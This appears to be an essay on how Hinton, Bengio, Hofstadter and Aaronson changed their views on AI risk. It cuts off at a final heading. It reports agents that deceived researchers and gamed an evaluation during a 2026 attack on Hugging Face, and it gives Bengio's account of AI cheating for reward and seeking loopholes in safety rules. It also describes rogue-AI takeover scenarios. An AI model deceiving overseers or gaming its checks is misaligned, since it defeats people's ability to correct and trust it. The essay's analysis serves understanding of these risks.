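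Hinton's proposal to give AI systems maternal instincts addresses the right part of the argument, which is what the systems will want. He accepts that they will be smarter than people and will probably be able to take control. But the proposal is more of a goal than a method. Evolution gave mothers their instincts, and nobody knows how to produce a reliable equivalent in a neural network.

A baby also probably doesn't control its mother. It can make her get up in the night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and when it needs a doctor. Babies grow up and make these decisions for themselves, but under Hinton's proposal humanity might never do so. We could be safe and well looked after, which is much better than extinction but might still count as an existential catastrophe.

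### His position in September 2026

Hinton is now more specific about which mistakes he expects a very intelligent system to make. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview Hinton gave to the Atlantic shortly after briefing senators in Washington. He imagined telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide that the best way was to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in.

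Hinton concedes that greater intelligence could prevent some mistakes like the one in Russell's example, where a machine follows its instructions too literally and uses up the oxygen while repairing the oceans. But a system can understand what people meant without caring about it. Hinton said that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal they have, rather than our well-being. He also thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people to get things done.

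Hinton has pointed to evidence he didn't have in 2023, the hack of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents, which had been instructed to find a way to exploit a software flaw, worked together and deceived the researchers about what they were doing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. The incident supports Hinton's claim that a system with an ordinary goal can form harmful subgoals that nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that such a system would seek lasting control over people, because the agents seem to have been pursuing something much narrower.

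His advice has changed more than his argument. In 2023 he told Rothman that he had no advice and was only warning people about what might be coming. He declined to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought China would not stop. By September 2026 he was calling for independent evaluators to test AI models on the government's behalf. He said the AI companies' support for slowing down was better than nothing but not enough, and that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

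## Why did Yoshua Bengio change his mind?

Yoshua Bengio was working on how machines reason when ChatGPT appeared, and his worry began with that problem rather than with how machines learn, as Hinton's did.

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, has studied neural networks since 1986. He recalls that for most of that time he thought of the work as pure science, too far from human abilities to do much harm. As companies took up the technology in the 2010s, he thought more about its effects on society. He wanted rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and believed that with such adjustments AI would be good for the world.

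Reading Russell's book in draft did not change this, and it was not Bengio's first encounter with the subject. In an interview recorded in April 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), he said he had known about the risk of losing control for more than a decade, partly through his student David Krueger.

There is little from before ChatGPT to check Bengio's memory against. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, recalled that Bengio had told the New York Times in 2019 that such worries were "ridiculous". But Wiblin had first quoted him differently, which Bengio denied, and Bengio thought he had been talking about the *Terminator* films, including their time travel. He did not dispute the substance, and said he had been hiding behind the belief that the danger was very distant.

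### The surprise about reasoning

Bengio wanted to give neural networks what psychologists sometimes call System 2 thinking, the slow, deliberate kind you use to work out whether a late train will still make your connection. Neural networks had already become very good at System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, as when you recognise a friend's face. He had started on System 2 almost a decade earlier with his work on attention, a method that lets a network pick out the most relevant parts of its input and that large language models now depend on.

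Bengio had argued in his papers that system 2 needed ingredients that existing networks lacked. He cites one of these papers, from 2022, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, so the evidence for this part of his earlier view doesn't rest on his memory alone.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. It gave incoherent answers to unusual questions, which suggested that it was still a long way from system 2 (slow, deliberate reasoning). But within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He decided that it had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected, and that it could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 was visibly better at this.

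Bengio cared more about how OpenAI had made GPT-4 better than about the improvement itself. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and mainly used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. If so, the ingredients he had been looking for might not be necessary. He had also spent over two years on a new way of training large networks that he thought might close the gap, so if more computing power was not enough, a method like his might be. Someone who had never studied the problem could have missed this and seen GPT-4 as just a better chatbot.

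OpenAI had not published the details, so Bengio was guessing about the design. In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he accepted that chatbots still did not reason or plan as well as people, and that fixing this might take new breakthroughs. But he added that nobody could rule out that one more trick on top of existing methods would be enough. Developers have since found a trick that helps. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes how they reward a model for correctly answering problems that a computer can check, and how the model learns to work through a problem in private text before answering.

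### A new timeline

Bengio had thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away. In August 2023, he estimated with 90% confidence that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. He also asked what would follow if it were only a few years away.

Bengio also accepted Hinton's argument that digital systems would not stop at the human level. He credits this to a talk Hinton gave in May 2023. By early April he had already signed the letter calling for a pause, so the talk may have strengthened his concern but could not have started it.

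Bengio read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, which made the shorter timeline more alarming. That spring, a program called AutoGPT showed that people could cheaply turn a chatbot into an agent that acted on the internet. Users had also found prompts that bypassed ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release.

Bengio says he hoped someone would prove him wrong. In the 2026 interview, he recalled that he sought out people who thought everything would be fine, but their arguments did not reassure him. His memory is consistent with what he wrote at the time in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023), where he explained that he was clarifying the arguments for himself because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

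### Why had he looked away?

Bengio gives a psychological reason for not acting on Russell's argument sooner. Researchers want to believe that their work does good, and the thought that it might be destructive is painful, so they brush it aside or settle for a reassuring argument. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Bengio calls this motivated cognition and also sees it in the AI companies, which believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He told Wiblin that his own motive was to feel good about his work, not to make money.

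Bengio says that love for his family overcame his resistance to the safety arguments, an explanation he has given more weight over time. When he wrote his August 2023 essay, his 20-month-old grandchild was very present in his thoughts. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that he had not taken the arguments seriously until he thought about his children's future. In 2026 he cited a Buddhist idea that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome an emotion, and that doing so takes another emotion.

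ChatGPT and GPT-4 led Bengio to expect human-level AI sooner, and love for his family seems to have made him act on that. Love can't be the whole explanation, because it gave him no reason to change his timeline. He also already had children when he read Russell, and his grandchild was almost a year old when ChatGPT came out.

His theory is also hard to use against anyone else. Wiblin pointed out that sceptics similarly say people worry because they have read too much science fiction or want to believe that their safety work is important. Wiblin finds this unpersuasive when people say it about him. Bengio agreed that people have to answer the other side's arguments one by one. Motivated reasoning may explain why he neglected Russell's argument for years, but it doesn't show that the argument was right.

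### Two kinds of caution

In his 2023 essay, Bengio uses the story of Fermi and Szilard to explain how reasonable colleagues can disagree so strongly. He draws on Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, for the point that caution means different things in scientific inquiry and in decision-making. The two physicists could agree on the 10% chance of a chain reaction and still disagree, because Fermi was being cautious as a scientist and Szilard as a decision-maker.

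Bengio thinks AI researchers should do both. This lets him demand precautions without claiming that catastrophe is likely, and he criticises people who are certain of doom as well as those who dismiss the risk as science fiction. But the story is persuasive partly because we know the chain reaction worked. Plenty of other 10% possibilities have come to nothing, and the comparison doesn't show how much to give up to guard against them.

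### How a rogue AI could arise

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published in May 2023, Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. He argued that people could build one:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people, largely because of the advantages of copying that Hinton describes.
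3. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligence that pursues them.
4. Such a system could be catastrophic unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming people.
5. Nobody knows how to provide that guarantee, so a rogue AI becomes possible as soon as superintelligence does.

Russell thinks the danger comes from a mistake in the objective. Bengio thinks the quickest route to disaster is for someone who wants to kill a great many people to deliberately give the system that goal, in which case it would be perfectly aligned with its user.

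He also describes how the danger could arise by accident, and compares it to the behaviour of corporations. Society wants companies to provide useful things without doing harm, but that is hard to write down, so it tells them to maximise profit within the law. Some companies then find loopholes, or lobby to change the law in their favour. In 2024 Bengio made the same point more abstractly, by imagining an AI whose developers give it a main goal and a set of safety rules written in ordinary language. If the goal is easy to achieve within the rules, there is no problem. If it is hard, the AI will search for a reading of the rules that permits what it needs to do, and more capable systems will be better at finding one.

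As Bengio says himself, the argument is only about what could happen. It also leaves out the AI that everyone else would have. By the time a murderous person could build a superintelligent AI, governments and companies would probably have many more systems like it. Those systems might help people survive an attack that could have destroyed humanity in 2023.

In a 2024 essay, Bengio responds to a version of this objection. He doubts that the good systems would reliably win, because some weapons favour the attacker. A rogue AI could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, leaving the defenders to look for a cure while people died. Human armies seldom use such weapons because the disease might spread to their own side, but an AI can't be infected. This is a good reason not to rely on the defenders, but it doesn't show that they would lose. That would depend on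 how early they could detect an attack and how well they had prepared.

### Who has to prove what?

*Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* goes through thirteen reasons for not worrying, many of which Bengio had heard in debates. His general reply is that with stakes this high, we should have very strong evidence of safety before we relax, and that none of the arguments comes close to providing it.

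One of the thirteen arguments is that human-level AI might never lead to superintelligence. Bengio replies that an AI could be dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it matched the best people at AI research. A company that had trained one such system could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break. Those copies might produce the intelligence explosion Good described, getting from human-level AI to superintelligence in months.

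Another objection is that worrying about AI is like Pascal's wager, in which the infinite rewards of heaven make it rational to bet on God, however unlikely it is that He exists. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would justify any sacrifice. Bengio answers that the probabilities are not tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk of harm on the scale of extinction at 5%. He admits that such figures are partly intuition and would not base policy on them alone.

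The essay's main weakness is that it requires strong evidence from only one side. Slowing down is risky too, because it would delay medical advances and might let a dictatorship build the most powerful systems first. Fortune (2025) quotes Bengio as saying that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of the destruction of our democracies, is unacceptable. But if racing ahead carried a 5% chance of losing control of AI, and slowing down carried a 3% chance of a permanent world dictatorship, both would be unacceptable by that standard. We would have to compare the risks, which nobody can estimate well.

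Bengio recognises this problem, and calls the competition with China a tragic dilemma. He replies that countries can work on capability and safety at the same time, and that a rogue superintelligence would be equally bad for all of them. This is a strong argument for spending more on safety research. It is a weaker argument for slowing down, because a country that did so might have to give up an advantage.

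### Scientist AI

Bengio wrote in May 2023 that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) developed this into a proposal called Scientist AI. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. LawZero began with about $30 million and a research team of just over a dozen, according to SUCCESS's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero Aims to Detect AI Deception*.

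Existing language models learn to predict what a person would write, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio thinks the first stage teaches them human drives and the second teaches them to please people. A Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate what is true. Its developers would use much the same text, but would treat only mathematical proofs, measurements and the output of computer programs as facts. They would treat everything else as evidence only that somebody said it, and the system would have to explain why. For example, if many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief.

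The result would be a system that estimates how likely any statement is to be true and how reliable that estimate is. It would have no preference about the outcome. Bengio proposes using it first as a guard on ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the agent could go ahead only if the chance was low enough.

By 2026 he wanted to turn it into an agent as well. One could ask it how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal and remain safe, then take the best one. This is a big step away from an AI with no agency, although he believes similar mathematics can guarantee its safety. The guarantee would cover only harm the AI did because of goals nobody had chosen, not harm people ordered it to do.

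Critics doubt that the approach would be so reliable in practice, or that it would arrive in time. When Wiblin interviewed Bengio, LawZero had raised about $35 million, but training a frontier system would cost billions. In the comments below the interview, Linch argued that in a war, an army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim would probably lose to an army whose AI does the shooting. Bengio's plan for an agent is meant to deal with this, but Linch did not see how that agent could perform as well as ordinary agents without their trial-and-error training. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought that even a perfectly honest system might not help, because many people would ask it how to build a superintelligence.

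### Why did he become more hopeful?

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. Three years earlier he had felt desperate and had no idea how to fix the problem, but he was now very confident that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. He attributed the change to his research at LawZero, and in April he told Wiblin that it was mostly due to about eight months of mathematical work on the conditions under which a Scientist AI would be safe.

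Bengio had changed his mind about whether the control problem had a technical solution, but apparently not about how soon AI would become dangerous. He also told Wiblin that people using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship was now probably more likely than loss of control, because he could see a way to avoid losing control. An irreversible dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe, so we can't tell from his greater optimism about control how far his overall estimate of the risk has fallen. He still would not accept a 1% chance that everyone dies.

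Bengio's second change of mind rests on weaker evidence than his first. In 2023 he responded to systems that anyone could test, and he reached a conclusion that was painful for him. In 2026 he was responding to his own theory, and he had not yet published the mathematics when he spoke to Wiblin. He admitted to Goldman that few others concerned about catastrophic risk shared his confidence. His account of motivated reasoning also applies here, because he now runs an organisation whose purpose is to build Scientist AI, and anyone in that position would want to believe that it will work. He may be right, but other researchers need to check the proofs and test whether real systems satisfy their assumptions.

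### After the summer of 2026

Earlier in 2026, Hampson's *Yoshua Bengio* quoted Bengio on the "Goldilocks accident" that worried scientists hoped for, one large enough to wake people up but too small to do serious damage. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July nearly fit that description. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that the world was at a moment of awakening.

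Bengio thought the causes lay in how companies train their models. A developer rewards a system during training, and afterwards the system still behaves as if the rewards were coming, so it may cheat if cheating would have scored well. It may also cooperate with other agents whose goals overlap with its own. This fits METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack. Bengio had given a similar warning in May 2023, when he said that AI systems might learn to cheat to maximise their reward. He expects such behaviour to become more serious as the systems improve, unless companies change how they train them.

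His public language became more urgent. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that he said people like him had long expected this. Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat* relays an interview in which he said the summer had made it clear that companies were building AIs that had their own goals and could escape. The incidents support his claim about unintended goals, but they were not loss of control in the strict sense.

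None of this seems to have reduced Bengio's confidence in his own solution. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said he was confident that people could create AI that demonstrably remains under human control. This is compatible with his alarm about the systems that companies were building, because his hope was for a different kind that nobody had yet built at scale. A week before the speech, Canada and Germany had awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, several times what it had raised by April. In late November, CBS News quoted him saying "we're racing towards huge dangers".

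## What did Douglas Hofstadter reverse, and what did he keep?

Hinton and Bengio both wanted to build machines that could learn or reason. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, was more interested in people. He wanted to know how a brain made of lifeless molecules can produce someone who says "I". Language models upset his view of human beings as well as his expectations about technology.

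Hofstadter's best-known words from 2023, about finding AI terrifying, are a small part of what he said in one interview. He had been publishing his views on AI for over forty years, so the interview can be compared with many earlier writings.

### *Gödel, Escher, Bach*

The interview is a June 2023 podcast episode, Amy Jo Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*. Hofstadter told Kim that his interest in the mind began in his teens. His youngest sister had brain damage, and when he started reading a book about the brain, it struck him that a physical object was responsible for everything we consider ourselves. At about the same age, he read about a proof by the logician Kurt Gödel. He drew on both ideas in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which came out in 1979 and won a Pulitzer Prize.

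Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to give mathematics a foundation in logic, in a work called *Principia Mathematica*. Russell knew that statements about themselves can lead to paradoxes, so he designed the system to exclude them. Gödel found a way around this:

1. He gave the symbols of the system code numbers, so that every formula and every proof had a number too.
2. Some statements about numbers then had a second meaning, as statements about formulas and proofs.
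3. He constructed a statement about numbers whose second meaning is that a certain formula has no proof.
4. That formula is the statement itself.

Hofstadter thought that something similar happens in a brain. At one level, neurons fire according to the laws of physics, and at another, the patterns of firing stand for things in the world, including the person whose brain it is. He called this a strange loop and argued that it makes a self. imatfaal (2013), in *The man who would teach machines to think*, quotes an Atlantic profile that describes it as a "level-crossing feedback loop". The levels also affect each other. Plus magazine's *Eternal golden braid* explains that ideas can have physical effects, so the thought that you are late can make your legs move faster.

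The comparison with Gödel is suggestive but proves nothing about consciousness. Gödel's statement refers to itself and nobody thinks it is conscious, so a self must require much richer self-representation.

Nothing in the theory requires neurons, and Hofstadter always believed that a computer could in principle think. He regarded philosophers who denied this, such as John Searle, as opponents. But he expected a thinking machine to take hundreds of years, and in a 2002 essay he wrote that he did not expect full human intelligence to come from "something far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain".

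### His record as a critic

One of his predictions had already failed by then. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), quoting the Atlantic profile, reports that Deep Blue could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov could evaluate a few dozen at most. Hofstadter concluded that chess was more mechanical than people had realised, and that human intelligence was as profound as ever.

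In the profile, Hofstadter complained that very few people in AI cared how human intelligence works. The New Atlantis highlighted the response of David Ferrucci, who had worked on Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system. Ferrucci agreed that what such systems process is barely a shadow of the things it represents, but he had mixed feelings about studying the mind himself because one person can only do so much.

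Hofstadter, who has translated literature, often used translation to make his case. In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017), he said Google Translate had turned a German sentence about a maid bringing in the soup into "The maid entered the soup." He warned of the Eliza effect, our tendency to assume that there is thought behind any words a machine produces. In a 2018 essay for the Atlantic, he added a test, which *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) reproduces. It describes a house where everything comes in pairs, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so both cars are *sa voiture*. A translator has to understand the point of the sentence to find another way of making it. Hofstadter's own method, which Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation* quotes, was to let the ideas "slosh back and forth" in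 his mind before looking for words in the second language.

Critics did not dispute that Google Translate made mistakes. Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) observed that Hofstadter was criticising the program for not translating as well as he did. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) accepted much of what he wrote about its quality, but rejected the complaint that it merely processes text, since people process text too. This objection is fair, because Hofstadter had shown that the program often failed to understand, but not that processing text could never lead to understanding.

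### Was GPT-3 clueless?

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, Hofstadter made his most confident statement about language models in an Economist article, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He described questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, and it answered October 2016. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a violin will break into four parts if someone drops a jelly bean on it.

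Hofstadter called GPT-3's answers "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, the model had no idea that it had no idea. He concluded that it had absorbed a huge amount of text but had no concepts behind its words. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls emails from the same period in which Hofstadter was more impressed by the model's blunders than by its abilities.

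The obvious reply was that GPT-3 could distinguish nonsense questions from sensible ones but answered both because it had learned to continue text, and in most text a question gets an answer. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* discusses a simple test in which the prompt told GPT-3 that some questions might be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real". With that prompt, it could reject many of them. Slides from the National Academies show a similar prompt, with "Nonsense" as the answer.

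Further tests gave mixed results. One commenter found that GPT-3 also output "yo be real" in response to a sensible question, who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were. It seemed unable to distinguish nonsense questions from sensible ones it couldn't answer. Another commenter changed the settings and got better answers, including that there was no record of an undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa.

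The best defence of Hofstadter in the comments is that the warning made GPT-3's task much easier. Suppose that GPT-3 initially gives any question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, and that the warning raises this to 1 in 3. With the warning, the odds start at 1 to 2, so the wording of the question has to multiply them by only 8 to reach 4 to 1, or 80% certainty. Without the warning, the wording has to multiply them by about 40,000. A superficial clue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same sentence, might be enough to multiply the odds by 8, but multiplying them by 40,000 probably requires knowing what the words mean.

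The warning made the test much easier, so passing it did not refute Hofstadter. But according to another comment, ChatGPT handled all his questions without any warning when it came out that November.

Hofstadter wrote that a machine with a strange loop was at least decades away, but he asked readers not to hold him to this, because the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

### What frightened him in 2014

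He had been alarmed about AI for years before he wrote that article. In a talk at Google in May 2014, he told about 20 engineers that he was terrified, and they seemed puzzled. Several of them had gone into AI after reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former doctoral student, described the meeting in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence*. She took her quotations from an interview she did with him afterwards, but says they accurately reflect his talk.

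A music program called EMI, which composed in the style of famous composers, had frightened him most. He played one of its mazurkas on his piano and was deeply troubled by how much it sounded like Chopin. Later, at the Eastman School of Music, a pianist performed a little-known mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. Many of the music faculty thought EMI's was the real Chopin.

According to Mitchell, Hofstadter was afraid that creativity, emotion and perhaps consciousness would turn out to be too easy to produce, not that AI would become too intelligent or malicious. If a small chip could do what Chopin did, the human mind would be shallower than Hofstadter had believed, and this would be upsetting even if the machines never hurt anyone.

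This seems right but incomplete, because her own quotations show that he also feared people would be overtaken. He strongly doubted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that self-improving AI would soon surpass us, yet he worried that it might be correct. He said that we would be relics, and that he did not want his children to be "left in the dust". He had already taken the prospect of superintelligent machines seriously enough to organise symposia on it in 1999 and 2000.

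He expressed the same fear publicly in the Quartz interview. He had always imagined machine intelligence approaching the human level but never passing it. The victories of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go, made him wonder whether it would pass that level and keep rising. He said we might then be to computers "as cockroaches or fleas are to us". He used the cockroach comparison again in 2023, when many people took it as a new alarm.

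### The 2023 interview

Hofstadter's new view of language models came from his old test for whether symbols have meaning. In the 1960s he wrote a program that produced grammatical sentences from randomly chosen words. Some were funny and some even sounded meaningful, which made him wonder how they differed from his own sentences. He decided that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world coherently and consistently over a long time, and his program's words didn't track anything.

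Hofstadter told Kim that today's systems track the world "a great deal". They still made absurd mistakes. He had recently seen ChatGPT produce a supposed proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, though 3 × 1 + 1 is 4. But the mistakes were becoming rarer, and he felt he had to start assigning meaning to the models' symbols. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness.

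This contradicts what he had written a year earlier, when he saw no concepts behind GPT-3's words, but he was now talking about newer models, so he could have been right both times. That summer, the columnist David Brooks reported a similar observation from Hofstadter about analogy, the subject of his research. Hofstadter said that two years before, AI could not reliably pick out the essence of a situation, and now it did so all the time.

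The last step of his argument, treating thinking alone as evidence of consciousness, is the weakest, because he gave no reason for it. In the Economist he had written that even a system with flexible concepts would not be conscious until it knew itself as well as people know themselves. He did not tell Kim that any chatbot had met this standard, though he admitted that we are on a slippery slope and don't know where.

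When asked how soon AI would surpass people, Hofstadter said that part of him thought 5 years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea. These estimates are far shorter than his earlier one of hundreds of years, though he had been losing confidence in that figure since the 1990s. They aren't directly comparable with his 2022 estimate of "decades", which was for machines becoming self-aware rather than outperforming people.

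He was much less definite about extinction. He said it was not clear that the systems would destroy us, but that it was "certainly conceivable". He didn't explain how it might happen or discuss misalignment or subgoals. He talked at length about humanity becoming a very small phenomenon beside something incomprehensible. He thought handing over to such successors might be acceptable if it took centuries, but not if it took a few years.

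This makes him unusual among those who came to worry more. He had come to expect AI to surpass people, perhaps soon, and had lost hope that anyone could stop its development, saying we may already have set the forest on fire. But he did not claim that AI would have harmful goals, and his only advice was caution. He even said that humans might be "rightly" eclipsed, because we forget things and contradict ourselves. That doesn't follow, since nobody thinks a forgetful person deserves to lose control of their life to someone with a better memory.

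### Can a one-way network think?

Hofstadter told Kim he was completely surprised that deep thinking could come from a feed-forward network. Language models are networks of this kind, so signals pass through them in only one direction, from the first layer of artificial neurons to the last. In a brain, signals also travel back, and Hofstadter had built his theory of the self on loops. The surprise made him suspect that the mind was less complex than he had imagined when he wrote his books.

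However, a language model does have a kind of loop when it writes. It runs the text so far through its layers to produce the next word, adds that word to the text, and runs the longer text through the same layers to produce another. If a model with 100 layers writes 500 words, the last word can depend on a chain of up to 50,000 steps from one layer to the next. This is a bit like working through a problem by making notes and rereading them.

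The loop carries little information per word. While choosing a word, the network calculates thousands of numbers at every layer. It can reuse some of these results when it processes later words, but information from the last layer can return to the first only through the chosen word. If the model has 50,000 words to choose from, its choice carries at most about 16 bits. Longer answers let more information through, as does the private text in which newer models write out their reasoning.

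This weakens Hofstadter's inference. The models' success does not show that thinking is possible without loops, because the models use a loop whenever they write more than one word. His old theory may have been closer to the truth than he feared. But not every loop is a strange loop. A thermostat also responds to the results of its own actions, yet it has no representation of itself. We can't tell whether language models represent themselves in any deep way just from knowing how text circulates through them.

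The objection also doesn't affect his other reasons for worry. Whatever its design, the network was doing things he had expected to be centuries away.

### GPT-4 in his own voice

In July 2023, within days of the podcast, the Atlantic published an essay by Hofstadter that sounded so different from the podcast interview that one online reader wondered whether the interview was a deepfake. Someone had sent Hofstadter an explanation of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, written by GPT-4 in the first person as if it were him. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) quotes him calling the text "a travesty from top to bottom".

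He had good grounds for complaint, because he remembered how he had really written the book. It grew out of a 32-page letter to a friend. Later, on a whim, he typed "fugue" above a dialogue that was nothing like one, which gave him the idea of writing dialogues structured like Bach's music. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (Mill, 2023) reproduces this story and Hofstadter's conclusion that GPT-4's version had "zero authenticity". He called such models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were filling the world with fakery. He thought they would undermine the truth on which society depends if people came to treat them as reliable authorities.

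Most of this is compatible with the podcast. A machine can surpass people at many tasks and still write a bad imitation of a particular man, and a society can lose track of what is true whether or not the machines understand anything. But there is some tension. In the essay he described a chatbot as "chatting randomly away" and stressed that such systems have no experience of the world outside text, whereas he had told Kim that their words tracked the world well enough to have meaning.

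The two pieces show that Hofstadter changed his mind about what machines could do and how quickly they were improving, but he did not come to like them any better. He disliked EMI in 2014 and GPT-4 in 2023 for much the same reason, that they imitated something he valued in people. His change of mind about capability is well documented, because the June 2022 article gives his earlier view in his own words and the podcast gives his reason for abandoning it. The evidence that he changed his mind about extinction is weaker, because he had no recorded estimate of that risk before and gave none afterwards.

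### Later statements

Hofstadter has since sounded more sceptical about machine consciousness. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus published Hofstadter's letter to a reader who believed that language models were becoming conscious. Hofstadter had received dozens of similar emails, many with excited talk about recursion. He replied that the models' writing on the subject was glib and empty, and that they had absorbed thousands of science fiction stories about conscious robots. He also warned about the Eliza effect, as he had in 2017. He wrote that being an "I" involves experiences in the physical world, such as suffering, joy and the fear of death.

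In the podcast, Hofstadter had said that with ChatGPT it felt as if something merited the word "I". The letter suggests that he had moved back towards his earlier position, or at least that reading so much of what the models wrote about themselves had made him less impressed. It does not suggest that he had stopped expecting the models to overtake us, which they could do without being conscious.

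Hofstadter was still frightened in November 2025, when James Somers, who had written the 2013 profile, interviewed him again. In *Open Mind*, a New Yorker article on the case that AI is thinking, Somers (2025) wrote that he had wondered whether Hofstadter would be excited that researchers might have found a mechanical account of the rudiments of thought, but Hofstadter sounded profoundly disappointed. He said the research confirmed many of his ideas but took away from the beauty of what humanity is. The mechanisms of creativity had been his holy grail when he was young, but now he wanted them to remain a mystery.

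## Who else moved toward concern between 2022 and 2026?

Language models surprised Scott Aaronson as much as they did Hofstadter, but he responded by going to work on them. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who mainly studies quantum computing, announced in *OpenAI!* in June 2022 that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety.

### Scott Aaronson

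In 2008 Aaronson wrote a blog post called *The Singularity Is Far*, and in 2009 he recorded a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning for years that AI could wipe out humanity. Aaronson said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that his "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning he couldn't tell whether it was tens, hundreds or thousands of years away. Critics brought up the recording in December 2023, and Aaronson admitted in *On being wrong about AI* that he should have taken the possibility of a transformation within a decade more seriously.

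Aaronson used to have a second reason for keeping his distance from AI safety. Even if the danger was real, he thought, people knew so little about a future superintelligence that anything they did about it would probably be useless or make things worse. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that makes pictures from written descriptions, changed his mind on both points. He had not expected such impressive models by 2022, and they made human-level AI seem close enough that worrying about it was prudent. They also gave safety researchers something to test their ideas on. His former student Paul Christiano had also begun to build a mathematical theory of AI safety, including how a weaker agent could check the work of a stronger one.

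His views seem to have changed more gradually than the announcement suggests. By the late 2010s he had written that his views on AI risk had evolved, after a program learned to beat all humans at Go without studying any human games. He also admits that he waited until the topic was respectable. He thought he had a principled reason, because he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against mainstream scientific opposition, but he allows that this reasoning may be self-serving.

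Aaronson thinks his mistake in 2009 was to demand proof only from people who predicted a dramatic change. He had treated not knowing when AI would arrive as a reason to assume that things would stay much the same. But if he was really unsure of even the order of magnitude of the wait, he should have been worried already. For example, if he had thought superhuman AI was equally likely to take 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years, or 1,000 to 10,000 years, he would have given it a one in three chance of arriving within a century.

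Aaronson has not become nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. In his March 2023 post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he wrote that friends had asked him why he wasn't more frightened. One of his reasons, which a reader quotes in the comments on his later post, is that education has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, so a more intelligent machine might have better goals too. The reader replied that Germany had some of the best universities in the world before the Nazis took over.

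Aaronson once gave a p(doom) of about 2%, with a half-joking explanation. He guessed that his most worried friends would consider 50% sane and that his other friends would say 0.1%, then took the geometric mean (the square root of their product). The result depends heavily on how small the sceptics' number is. If they had said 0.01%, his p(doom) would have fallen to 0.7%, while raising the worried friends' figure to 90% would only have brought it to 3%.

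The 2% also covers only one kind of disaster, in which a superintelligence destroys everyone in pursuit of a trivial goal, such as making paperclips. He puts a much higher probability on an existential catastrophe in which AI plays some part, such as a nuclear war that it helps to cause. He changed his mind mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive and whether to work on its safety, and much less about whether it would turn against us.

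### Surprise with and without alarm

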